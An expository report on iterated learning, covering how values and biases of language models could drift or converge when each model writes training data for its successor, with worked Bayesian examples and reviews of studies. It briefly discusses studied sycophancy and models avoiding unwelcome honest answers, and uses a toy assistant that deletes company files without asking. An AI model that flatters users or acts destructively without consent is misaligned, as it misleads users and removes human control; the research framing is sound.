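# The inductive prior of a trained language model and the values it would attract

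## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and, with further training, answers questions, writes code and carries out tasks. People used to write most of the text it learns from, but models now write a growing part of it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes developers who prompt a model for instructions, dialogues, reasoning and whole training corpora, and use the results to train and evaluate other models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2026 that Claude writes practice conversations and sample answers and ranks possible responses, all of which can be used to train later versions of Claude.

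Suppose one model writes much of the training data for its successor, which does the same for the next model, and so on for twenty rounds. Each model has some leaning in how it treats people, such as toward candour or toward comfort. Where do those leanings end up, and what determines that?

Researchers in language evolution study the general form of this question under the name iterated learning, in which each learner learns from data that the previous learner produced. One run of the process is a chain, and each learner in it is a generation. With language models, a generation can be a newly trained model or a fresh call to the same one. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that under certain conditions the starting point stops affecting the chain, which settles on what the learners were already inclined to believe. If something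 similar holds for language models, the values of the twentieth model depend less on the first model's text than on an inclination that all twenty share. A state that chains approach from many starting points is called an attractor. Nobody has yet established which stage of making a model produces the inclination, or which values it would favour.

### Hypotheses, priors and posteriors

Bayesian statistics gives "inclined to believe" an exact meaning. A woman reaches her bus stop two minutes after the scheduled departure and finds nobody there. Two hypotheses, or accounts of the world, could explain the empty stop. Either the bus has gone or it is late. After months on this route, she knows that the bus runs late four days in five. Her prior is the weight she gives each hypothesis before she looks at the stop, which is 0.8 for "late" and 0.2 for "gone".

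The empty stop is her data. Once a bus has left, the stop is empty nine times in ten. While a late bus is still on its way other passengers are usually waiting, and the stop is empty only three times in ten. These figures are likelihoods, the probability of the data if a given hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

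P(gone | empty) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

The result is the posterior, the weight to give a hypothesis after seeing the data. The empty stop favours "gone" by three to one, but given her prior, she is still right to wait. A visitor who has never used the route and starts from 0.5 for each hypothesis sees the same empty stop, reaches a posterior of 0.75 for "gone", and walks.

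Griffiths and Kalish recommend thinking of a prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis. The woman at the stop needs evidence stronger than four to one before "gone" becomes the better bet, and the visitor needs hardly any. Griffiths and Kalish also warn against assuming that a prior is inborn. It includes everything apart from the present data that makes a hypothesis easy or hard to adopt, such as earlier experience in other areas, limits of memory and the tendencies of the learning method. If thick fog hides the stop, the woman's posterior is the same as her prior. Researchers who want to observe a learner's prior therefore give the learner very little evidence.

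For a language model, a hypothesis is a way of continuing text or of behaving toward a user. The prior describes how the model generalises. It is one way to write down the model's inductive bias, which is anything, other than the data, that makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another. No model actually keeps a list of hypotheses and multiplies out the weights. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies the scheme to models that train on their own output, with inductive bias in the role of the prior. The paper calls the parallel a structural correspondence and not a mathematical equivalence, and that caution seems right.

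### How a language model is made

Engineers begin with an architecture, which fixes how many layers the network has and how information passes between positions in the text. They then fill it with random numbers, called its initial weights, so at this stage the network contains no facts or opinions. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion weights, whose initial values were drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.009 and the tails cut off at three standard deviations.

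The network is then pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens more probable. Trinity Large was pretrained on 17 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no post-training. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. Its weights hold grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that predicting novels, speeches and forum quarrels requires modelling the characters who speak in them, so the network learns a large repertoire of characters during pretraining.

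Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three steps. The Allen Institute for AI released the data for every step of its Olmo 3 models, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe what went into the version that reasons before it answers:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on prompts paired with good answers. Olmo 3 used about 2.3 million such examples, and two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the answers.
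- Preference optimisation works on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model on people's judgements. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and learns from the pairs directly. Olmo 3 took its preferred answers from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and its rejected ones from a tiny relative, Qwen3 0.6B. "Better" here meant "by the bigger model".
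- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers, scores them, and strengthens whatever scored well. Programs can check mathematics and code. For open-ended conversation, Qwen3 32B acted as the judge and gave each answer a mark between 0 and 1.

Researchers disagree about what post-training leaves in the weights. Marks and colleagues propose that it refines one character from the model's repertoire, the Assistant, and that each training example serves as evidence about what sort of character would reply that way. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reviews a related idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns what it knows in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it the format and style of a reply. Under both accounts, the base model's inclinations matter a great deal.

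The two phases are also not always clearly separate. The Olmo 3 team included instructions and worked reasoning in the last part of base training to prepare for post-training. *It's All Training*, a paper from September 2026, describes models that learn from synthetic text in a single stage, with no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning afterwards.

### Three places the prior could come from

The inclination that a chain of models would settle on has three candidate sources. The architecture prior is the preference among functions that comes from the network's design, initialisation and training algorithm, before the network has seen any text. The pretrained prior is a base model's preference among behaviours, which is the starting point for fine-tuning. The post-trained prior is a finished assistant's preference among behaviours when the prompt gives little evidence about what to do.

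An example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a user has spent four years on a novel, pastes in the first chapter, and asks whether the book is ready for literary agents. The book isn't ready, and nothing in the message indicates how frank a reply the user wants.

An architecture prior cannot favour honesty here, since a network with random weights has no representation of a novel or an agent, but it can favour some kinds of rule over others. For example, an architecture might learn uniform rules more easily than rules with exceptions. After a few examples, such a network would more readily learn "praise every chapter" than "praise the good ones and explain what is wrong with the rest", but it would learn "criticise every chapter" just as readily. The data would determine which uniform rule it learned.

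The pretrained prior depends on how people in the training text respond to one another's writing. Strangers on a critique forum can be brutal and friends tend to be kind, so the base model's reply would vary with the kind of page the prompt resembles. The post-trained prior depends on the example answers, the preference pairs and the judge. If the judge gave higher marks to warm replies, the assistant will probably praise the chapter. If the developers rewarded tactful honesty, it will say gently that the book needs another draft. So the three priors could favor indiscriminate praise, a harsh forum-style critique and a kind but truthful verdict for the same chapter.

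They are layers more than rivals, because each stage of training starts from what the last one left. The mathematics of DPO makes this explicit. The method keeps a frozen copy of the model from before the stage, written π_ref, and the ideal outcome of the training gives an answer y to a prompt x the probability

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where r is a score that the preference pairs imply and β sets how closely the model must stay to the copy. This is the shape of Bayes' rule, with the earlier model in the place of the prior. If the earlier model praises the weak chapter nine times in ten and is candid once, candour overtakes praise only when its score is higher by more than β × ln 9, or about 2.2β. The Olmo 3 team dropped the corresponding restraint from its reinforcement learning. Even there, though, a model can earn reward only for answers that it sometimes produces.

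Which layer matters for a chain depends on where each generation starts. If every generation is a new network that starts with random weights and learns only from its predecessor's text, the learners share only the architecture prior. Guo and colleagues fine-tune the same base model each time, so their learners share a pretrained prior. A chain of fresh calls to one finished assistant uses the post-trained prior. Commercial practice mixes these and adds new human text at every round. Results from one kind of chain don't automatically carry over to another.

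Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is the closest thing to the novelist's case that researchers have traced through training, and they disagree about its origin. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an early report of it in base models that did not replicate on OpenAI's base models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, trace most of it to pretraining and SFT. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, find that the amount of yielding usually predates post-training, but that the questions on which a model yields mostly do not, so the answer to "which prior?" may differ even between two aspects of one trait.

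### What counts as a value

In this report, a value is a stable tendency to prefer some outcomes or kinds of conduct over others. Having a value in this sense does not imply having feelings or consciousness. Researchers study values in four main ways.

One method is the forced choice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, show a model two tasks, have it name one, and then make it start that task. From many such pairs they estimate a score s for each option, such that the probability of choosing option i over option j is 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)). They also correct for models that tend to pick whichever option is in a particular position. Surveys take less work. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard psychological questionnaire of 40 short portraits of people and asked each model how well each portrait described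 it. In games, researchers watch how a model acts when it faces a trade-off. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier design in which a player collects points but is penalized, for example by being shut down, for reaching the maximum. Researchers can also ask a model to write out the principles that it, or its successor, should follow.

These methods can give conflicting results for the same model. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows economists' distinction between stated preferences, which a subject reports when asked a general question, and revealed preferences, which show in choices about concrete cases. An assistant might rank honesty first on a questionnaire but still avoid the novelist's question when free to choose which question to answer. All 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Huang and colleagues compared questionnaire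 scores with choices in dilemmas from Reddit and found a correlation of only about 0.3 for models. The correlation for people was about 0.4, so the gap is not unique to models.

Part of the gap between a model's stated and revealed values comes from how they are measured. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the two agree much better when models are allowed to say they are neutral on the abstract questions. When models are also allowed to answer "depends" in the concrete cases, many do so constantly, and the agreement falls to zero or below. A single figure for how closely a model's choices match its stated values therefore means little unless the answer format is also given.

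In a chain, how a model behaves should usually matter more than the values it states, because the next generation is trained on its replies rather than its answers to a questionnaire. The exception is a chain that passes on written principles, where the stated values are the training data.

### Why a small leaning could matter

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and people working on it increasingly rely on models to write, filter and grade training data. Rewriting is the least noticeable of these jobs. Sirovatka and colleagues report that the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for the Trinity models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages, for example as questions and answers or in a more instructive tone. A rephrased page keeps its subject, but the model determines the emphasis and style, so its default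 leanings could enter the data unnoticed.

Developers know that a model can pick up values from borrowed text. When Ettinger and colleagues filtered the reasoning that other models had written for Olmo 3, they removed examples with too many Chinese characters or with Chinese political values. This is a case of selection, meaning any filter, judge or reward that decides which outputs reach the next generation. Selection can cancel a leaning, or strengthen it if the judge shares the writer's preferences.

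Suppose the first model gives a frank verdict on 60 percent of weak manuscripts, and each successor softens 3 in every 100 of the frank verdicts it would otherwise have copied. Someone comparing two neighbouring generations would probably not notice the change, but after twenty generations the share of frank verdicts would be 0.6 × 0.97^20, or about 33 percent. This calculation assumes that nothing counteracts the softening. In practice, fresh human text and developers' checks counteract it in every round, and the drift stops when the two effects balance.

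## What the mathematics of iterated learning proves

Griffiths and Kalish proved their theorem for idealised learners who follow Bayes' rule exactly. Every learner starts with the same prior and sees only the data its predecessor produced. It computes the posterior and samples from it, which means adopting one hypothesis at random according to the posterior probabilities. It then uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner. Over many generations, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw.

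### The proof

Let p(h) be the prior probability of hypothesis h, and p(d | h) the probability that a learner who holds h produces data d. Averaging p(d | h) over the prior gives the overall probability of the data, p(d) = Σ_h p(d | h) p(h).

Imagine that the chain has already reached the prior, so the current learner holds h with probability p(h). The data it passes on then have probability p(d), and the next learner adopts a hypothesis h′ with probability

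Σ_d p(h′ | d) p(d) = Σ_d [p(d | h′) p(h′) / p(d)] p(d) = p(h′) Σ_d p(d | h′) = p(h′)

The first step uses Bayes' rule. The two p(d) terms then cancel, and the last sum is one because it adds the probabilities of all possible data. One more generation therefore leaves the prior unchanged, so the prior is the stationary distribution of the chain.

The chain gets there from any starting point only if it can also move from every hypothesis to every other. If two hypotheses never produce the same data, each learner can tell for certain which one its predecessor held, and the chain keeps its first hypothesis forever. A little noise or overlap in the data is enough to prevent this. Every learner then uses the prior, while the first learner's data enter the process only once.

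Statisticians had used the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, for decades. When a joint distribution over two quantities is too complicated to draw from directly, they draw the first quantity given the current value of the second, then the second given the new value of the first, and repeat. The pairs eventually follow the joint distribution. In iterated learning, the two quantities are the hypothesis and the data. Learning draws a hypothesis given the data, and production draws data given the hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish could therefore apply known results about Gibbs sampling, including that the distance to the limiting distribution shrinks geometrically.

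### An example with two values

Suppose an AI assistant looks after a company's files and holds one of two values. An assistant that holds "defer" usually asks a person before deleting anything, while one that holds "act" usually deletes without asking. Every assistant in the chain has a prior of 0.6 for "defer" and 0.4 for "act". Each assistant passes one record of what it did to the next, and the record matches its value with probability 0.8.

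A successor that sees a record of asking gives "defer" a posterior of 0.48 / 0.56 = 0.857. If the record shows a deletion without asking, the posterior for "defer" is 0.12 / 0.44 = 0.273. The chance that the successor adopts "defer" is then

- from a predecessor that held "defer": 0.8 × 0.857 + 0.2 × 0.273 = 0.740
- from a predecessor that held "act": 0.2 × 0.857 + 0.8 × 0.273 = 0.390

The limit L must satisfy L = 0.740 L + 0.390 (1 − L), which gives L = 0.6, the prior. Each generation multiplies the distance to the limit by 0.351, the difference between the two chances before rounding. If the first assistant holds "act", the probability of "defer" in the next four generations is 0.390, 0.526, 0.574 and 0.591.

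No single chain stays at one value, though. It keeps switching between the two and spends about 60 percent of its generations at "defer". Sampling also doesn't strengthen a preference, so a 60:40 preference in the learners is still 60:40 after a thousand generations. With this kind of learner, a mild inclination toward a bad value would make that value appear in only a minority of generations.

### More data, slower convergence

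The amount of data passed between generations doesn't affect the limit, but it greatly affects how long the chain takes to get there. With more records, a successor identifies its predecessor's value more reliably and so departs from it less often. The table gives the number of generations before a chain that starts at "act" has a probability of "defer" within 0.01 of 0.6.

| Records per generation | Factor per generation | Generations needed |
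|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.351 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.806 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.949 | 78 |

With 50 records, the chance that a successor abandons "act" is below 1 in 100,000 per generation, according to a bound in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016). The paper shows that to keep the original hypothesis from ever disappearing, the amount of data need only grow with the logarithm of the generation number. By its formula, 52 records for the first successor, 85 for the twentieth and 128 for the thousandth are enough to keep each at "act" with a probability of at least 95 percent.

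This matters for language models because they train on far more than 50 examples. Most of those examples have little bearing on whether an assistant should ask before deleting a file, so only the informative ones count. Even so, a chain with a wide bottleneck could stay close to its first model's values for longer than anyone would run it. The theorem describes a chain's long-run behavior, and twenty generations may be far too few to reach it.

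### A test with people

In *Iterated learning* (2007), Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky tested the prediction on 288 psychology students. Each student saw a horizontal bar on a screen and had to guess the height of a matching vertical bar. During training, a third bar showed the correct height after each guess. After 50 training trials, the student answered 50 test trials without feedback, and those answers became the next student's training data. None of the students knew that anyone else would learn from their answers.

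The experiment had 32 chains of nine students each. The first student in a chain learned one of four relations: height rising in a straight line with width, height falling in a straight line, a U-shaped curve, or a random pairing. Earlier studies had shown that people find the rising line easiest to learn and guess it before they have any evidence. Within a few generations, 28 of the 32 chains were producing the rising line. The other four were producing a falling line when the experiment ended, and three of them had started with that relation.

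This is good evidence for the main prediction, since even random pairings turned into the relation that people already favoured. It cannot show whether people sample from their posterior, because learners who always chose the most likely relation would also end up mostly at the rising line. Kalish and colleagues note that mapping the stationary distribution in detail would take far more data.

### Learners that pick the likeliest hypothesis

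A learner that always adopts the most probable hypothesis behaves differently. In the example, an assistant with a prior of 0.6 on "defer" adopts "defer" after seeing a record of asking. After seeing a deletion without asking, it adopts "act", which scores 0.32 against 0.12 for "defer". Each generation therefore adopts "defer" with probability 0.8 if the previous one held "defer" and 0.2 if it held "act", so the limit is 0.5 and the prior has no influence on it. If the prior is 0.9, a single record cannot outweigh it, because "defer" still scores 0.18 against 0.08 after a deletion without asking. Every generation after the first then holds "defer", and the limit is 1.0.

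The amount of data also changes the limit for these learners. With a prior of 0.6 and two records per generation, learners follow the prior when the records disagree, and the limit rises to 0.9. With three records there are no ties, and the limit falls back to 0.5. Griffiths and Kalish found similar effects in a simulation with 260 artificial languages, including four regular ones that together had half of the prior probability. When learners sampled, regular languages appeared about half the time, however much data each generation saw. When learners picked the likeliest language and saw only one example, irregular languages disappeared, but they returned as the number of examples grew.

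A weak leaning can grow into near-certainty, but only with certain learners and amounts of data. It is unclear which kind of learner a language model is. Griffiths and Kalish mention that gradient-based training of a neural network can be seen as a search for the most probable hypothesis. But a trained network produces text by sampling, and it can represent many kinds of writer at once without settling on one. For models that learn from examples in a prompt, *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) looks for ways to distinguish sampling from deterministic decisions.

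### Outside data and mixed populations

The theorem also assumes that learners see nothing except their predecessor's data. Suppose that each generation has an even chance of learning from an outside source instead, and that the source shows deletion without asking 80 percent of the time. A learner that draws the outside source adopts "defer" with probability 0.390, just as if its predecessor had held "act". The limit now satisfies

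L = ½ (0.390 + 0.351 L) + ½ (0.390)

and falls from 0.60 to 0.47. A steady supply of outside evidence thus has a lasting effect, whereas the first model's data have none. It can even reverse which value is more common.

Another assumption is that all learners have the same prior. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) simulated chains of learners with different priors. The hypothesis was the rate at which speakers of an artificial language follow a grammatical rule. A learner's prior acts like a set of imaginary earlier observations. Half of the learners had a weak prior in favour of the rule, equivalent to three observations, and expected speakers to follow it 67 percent of the time. The other half had a strong prior against it, equivalent to eleven observations, and expected speakers to follow it 9 percent of the time. The average expectation was 38 percent, but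 the chain converged to 27 percent.

A learner that sees n real observations and has a prior worth k observations gives the data a weight of n / (n + k). With ten observations, the weakly biased learners give the data a weight of 10/13, while the strongly biased ones give it only 10/21. The weakly biased learners therefore pass on much of what they learned from the others and have little influence on the others. In a more extreme case, 95 percent of learners had no preference and 5 percent had a very strong preference for the rule. That minority raised adherence to the rule across the whole chain to almost 80 percent. When learners picked the most likely hypothesis instead of sampling, nearly all of them followed the rule by the hundredth generation.

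In a chain that alternates between models from different developers, the model that shifts least in response to the others' output might likewise have the most influence on the outcome. The average preference across the models would then be a poor guide to that outcome.

Navarro and colleagues also show that a chain of learners who share a prior can fail to converge to it if they misjudge their evidence. They simulated jurors who had all seen the same trial but treated the previous juror's vote as new information. Each juror gave the plaintiff a prior probability of 60 percent, yet the chain drifted to 67 percent because the jurors counted the same evidence twice. A language model could make a similar mistake if it treats its predecessor's text as independent confirmation of what it already learned from the same human sources.

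Griffiths and Kalish showed that in a very large population the share of learners holding each hypothesis converges to its prior probability, provided each learner learns from one randomly chosen teacher. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, dropped that condition. With a prior of 0.6 for one of two grammars and three utterances per learner, each potentially from a different speaker, the favoured grammar ended up with about 98 percent of the population, unless it started with less than about 45 percent of speakers, in which case the other grammar became dominant. The final state therefore depended on the starting state, which the original theorem rules out.

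Smith's learners had to choose a single grammar even when their data were mixed, which exaggerated the more common one. A language model trained on many authors does not have to choose just one. Smith suggests that the original result might hold again if learners account for their data coming from several speakers.

### Adding selection, and applying the theory to language models

Developers rarely pass on everything a model writes. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to chains with selection and tested it on language models. Each generation has three phases. In the imitation phase, a learner with the original prior updates on its predecessor's data. In the interaction phase, it carries out a task or receives feedback, which rules out hypotheses that fail. In the transmission phase, it picks the most probable remaining hypothesis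 and generates data from it.

According to their first proposition, a long enough chain puts all its probability on one hypothesis, which is a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that survive the interaction phase. If the learners sampled instead, the chain would settle on the prior over the surviving hypotheses, rescaled to sum to one.

A simulation with ideal Bayesian learners illustrates this. The learners had to name four objects, a circle and a box in each of two colours. Their prior favoured languages with short descriptions, and the shortest description belongs to a language that uses the same name for everything. With imitation alone, the chain settled on that language, which is useless for communication. Ren and colleagues then added a game in which a partner had to identify the object from its name. The game selected against ambiguous languages, and the chain settled on systematic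 ones, with one symbol for colour and one for shape.

The proof relies on a similarity to the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which fits a model when some of the data are hidden. The algorithm fills in the hidden data using its current hypothesis, picks the hypothesis that best fits the completed data, and repeats. In iterated learning, learners generate all the data, so all of them count as hidden and only the prior is left to maximise. Griffiths and Kalish had already drawn this comparison but concluded, more cautiously, that hypotheses would follow a distribution roughly centred on the prior's peak, with a spread that depends on how often hypotheses change.

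The cautious version seems right. In the example of "defer" and "act", a learner with a prior of 0.6 that picks the most likely value will follow the majority of its records whenever their number is odd. However large that odd number is, the chain's limit is 0.5, and it never settles on "defer". Ren and colleagues point out that large data sets slow the process. Their proposition is best read as describing a tendency, and it needs further conditions when the list of hypotheses is finite.

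#### Learning from examples in a prompt

Their second proposition concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Building on earlier work by Xie and colleagues, they treat the pattern as a hidden hypothesis h. The probability of new output d, given n examples D, is then an average over hypotheses:

P(d | D) ∝ ∫ p(d | h) exp(n r(h)) p(h) dh

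Here r(h) is the average log-likelihood of the examples under h, minus their average log-likelihood under h*, the hypothesis that produced them. For any other hypothesis, r(h) is typically negative, so that hypothesis's term shrinks toward zero as n grows, and only the term for h* remains. The model then generates as if from the most probable hypothesis alone.

This argument works for large n, but a prior matters most when n is small. With few examples, a learner still averages over hypotheses, and Griffiths and Kalish proved that learners who average in this way produce statistically the same chain of data as learners who sample a single hypothesis. So an ideal Bayesian model that writes its output by plain sampling should reproduce its prior without exaggerating it. A low temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable outputs, would push it to exaggerate the prior.

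#### The experiments

Ren and colleagues first used a reasoning puzzle in which certain objects turn on a light. From a few examples, a model wrote a rule that labelled each of five objects "on", "off" or "undetermined", so there were 243 possible rules. It then generated new examples from its rule, and the next call to the model used those examples. They ran this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B. The spread of probability over the rules fell almost to zero within a few generations, and faster at low temperature.

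They could not measure the prior itself, because the model needed at least one example to produce a rule, so they manipulated it. They renamed one object "screen" and added to the instructions a sentence about turning off the screen after the experiment. This made rules that label the screen "off" more probable, although the sentence had nothing to do with the puzzle. When the examples gave only weak evidence, chains settled on "off" at five of the six strengths of bias they tried. Strong evidence delayed the bias's effect.

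Selection improved the results. Ren and colleagues gave the first generation eight examples and counted how many the final rule still explained. They also recorded how often a chain reached the intended rule, which explained all eight and labelled the screen "off". With an older version of GPT-3.5, the final rule explained an average of 4.8 examples under imitation alone, 7.0 when the model checked its own rules, and 7.7 when an external program checked them. Chains reached the intended rule 15, 20 and 45 percent of the time, respectively. Self-checking was less dependable than the program; for Claude 3 Haiku, it lowered the success rate from 30 to 15 percent, while the program raised it to 50.

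In another experiment the hypothesis was implicit. A model invented acronyms, each with a list of words to match, and each generation saw the 20 examples from the previous one. The researchers counted how many acronyms were common English words. Chains without selection that started with 4 to 10 common words out of 20 ended with more than 92 percent common words, while a chain that started with only 2 ended at 44 percent. Passing on only uncommon acronyms kept the final share between 22 and 50 percent. The models evidently favored familiar words, and a filter could limit this bias once the researchers knew about it.

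The last experiment changed the weights of Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta. Llama repeatedly wrote answers, another language model ranked them for helpfulness, and DPO trained Llama on the best and worst. Its answers grew much longer than those of a version trained by ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. Asking the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth without much loss of helpfulness, but asking too forcefully made the answers worse.

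This experiment is much weaker evidence about priors than the other two. The judge may have favored long answers, in which case selection caused the growth. The model also kept its changed weights between rounds, so the later rounds did not start from the original prior.

### What each generation starts from

The theorem depends on every generation starting with the same full prior. In a chain of language models, that prior consists of whatever the developers reset or supply again unchanged at each generation, so what they reset and resupply determines which prior, if any, the chain converges to.

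Networks trained from scratch on their predecessor's text share only the architecture prior, but in practice developers would probably add human text. Suppose they add the same fixed collection F every time. A learner's posterior is then proportional to

p(d | h) × p(F | h) × p(h)

The last two factors are identical for every learner, so together they act as the prior. A chain of sampling learners converges to p(h | F), the posterior a learner would have after training on only the human text. In the two-value example, giving every assistant the same extra record of a deletion made without asking would lower the limit for "defer" from 60 to 27 percent. A few well-chosen documents included in every generation's training data could therefore matter more than the first model's entire output.

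When developers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model in each generation, the chain's limit reflects the combined effect of the pretrained prior and the fine-tuning method. Researchers cannot use that limit to determine how much of the prior came from the architecture and how much from the pretraining text.

When a chain is made of fresh calls to a finished assistant, every call repeats the instructions in the prompt and draws on the post-trained prior. The sentence about the screen shows how much such instructions can matter. The chain therefore shows what the assistant is inclined to do under particular instructions.

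If each round of training starts from the previous round's weights, the learner does not return to a fixed prior. Chazelle and Wang remark that the experiment with people fails if one person plays all the roles in turn, because that person remembers the earlier rounds. An ideal learner that follows Bayes' rule in this way uses its posterior from one round as its prior for the next and generates new data from its current beliefs. On average, such data leave its beliefs unchanged, but chance moves them up and down until the learner is practically certain of one value. For example, an assistant that starts with a probability of 0.6 for "defer" drops to 0.273 if the first record it sees shows deletion without asking. If it carries that belief forward, it has a 27 percent chance of settling on "defer" for good. If it instead reset to its original prior each round, the probability of "defer" would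 return to 60 percent.

Real training adds a judge, and even a small preference of the judge's can build up. With DPO, the scores add up across rounds if the frozen copy in each round is the model from the round before. For example, the model that praises a weak novel chapter nine times in ten and is candid once might be trained with a judge that gives candour an advantage of 0.5β in every round. Candour would then overtake praise in the fifth round and continue to gain. If every round instead started from the original model and used the same scores, candour would stay at about 15 percent.

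## Measuring a model's prior with chains of prompts

If a chain of Bayesian learners settles on their shared prior, a researcher can measure that prior by running a chain until it settles. Psychologists have done this with people since the 2000s. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) adapted the procedure to language models. Each generation is a fresh call to the same model, and only a few numbers pass from one call to the next.

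### Iterated in-context learning

One of their chains is about how long men live. The first prompt gives a man's current age, say 30, and asks what age he will reach. If the model answers 78, a program picks a new age at random between 1 and 78, perhaps 52, and asks the same question about a 52-year-old in a new conversation, so the model can't see its earlier answer. If the model then answers 80, the program picks an age between 1 and 80, and so on. Once the distribution of answers stops changing from round to round and no longer depends on the starting age, the researchers treat it as the model's prior for male lifespan.

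Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds per task on OpenAI's GPT-4. They set the temperature to 1, at which a model draws each token according to its own probabilities. Psychologists had already given most of the tasks to chains of people. Six tasks concerned everyday quantities. The chains settled after two rounds for lifespans, three for cake baking times and eleven for film grosses. GPT-4's most common answers matched people's. Its distribution differed most from theirs for the reigns of pharaohs, which people overestimate because they assume modern lifespans. GPT-4's answers were more realistic.

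In another task, GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments were active without a certain protein and how many of 16 were active with it, and estimated how strongly the protein acts. These chains took seven or eight rounds. Zhu and Griffiths then tested whether the elicited prior could predict GPT-4's judgements about new samples. Predictions that combined this prior with the new data by Bayes' rule correlated with those judgements at 0.86 for proteins that activate genes and 0.79 for proteins that suppress them. With a flat prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.72. The elicited prior therefore added little, and the predictions' accuracy came mostly from the data in the prompt. The comparison with people is also loose, because Zhu and Griffiths had only published graphs of the human priors to work from and compared the shapes by eye.

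Chains can also get answers to questions that models tend to avoid when asked directly. Zhu and Griffiths gave GPT-4 a year for one milestone, such as human-level AI, and asked for the year of the next. The median answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. There is no human chain to compare these answers with.

The theorem behind the procedure assumes that learners interpret data by the same rule that produces the data. Here a program produces the data, and the model has to guess the program's rule. The program picks an age evenly from a man's whole life, so an age of 50 is more probable for a man who dies at 60 than for one who dies at 100. A model could instead read the question as being about men who have survived to 50, in which case the age does not favour the shorter life. The chain would then settle on a distribution proportional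 to h × p(h), where p(h) is the prior probability of lifespan h, which gives long lives too much weight. A prior with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 15 would come out with a mean of 78. That error is small, but the same misreading would matter much more for film takings, which vary far more than lifespans.

In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) ran chains of this kind on BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. At each step, a program hid one randomly chosen word of a sentence and BERT replaced it. After thousands of steps, the resulting sentences reflected BERT's prior. BERT had no post-training and was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, so the researchers could compare 5,000 of these sentences with its training text. Word frequency rankings in the two correlated at 0.75, or 0.83 without the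 rare words. BERT produced slightly more nouns and fewer verbs and prepositions than appear in the training text. The training text thus seems to account for much of this prior, apart from a small tilt toward simple noun phrases.

### A prior about trust

The application that comes closest to measuring a value uses the Trust Game from behavioural economics. Players A and B each receive $10. A sends some of this money to B, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and B decides how much to send back. A risks losing the money, so the fraction of the tripled amount that B returns measures B's trustworthiness.

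In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) ran chains on 20 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families. Each prompt has the model imagine that it is a researcher and shows it the results of five earlier pairs, in which A sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. The model replies with only a number, its prediction of the fraction of 100 tokens that a new player B will return. If the number is 0.4, a program simulates five new players who return each dollar with probability 0.4, and these results go into the next prompt. For each model, Yan and colleagues started 30 chains from each of nine fractions between 0.1 and 0.9 and ran all 270 for 30 rounds.

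Every model's chains settled, typically within 20 rounds, according to a standard statistic that compares the variation between chains with the variation inside them. A Bayesian learner would take about that long. The $75 that the five players receive in total counts as 75 observations, and a prior with the average and spread of the human results would count as about 17 more. Each round would then shrink a chain's distance from the prior's mean to 75/92 of what it was, on average. A chain that started at 0.9 would, on average, be within 0.01 of that mean after 20 rounds.

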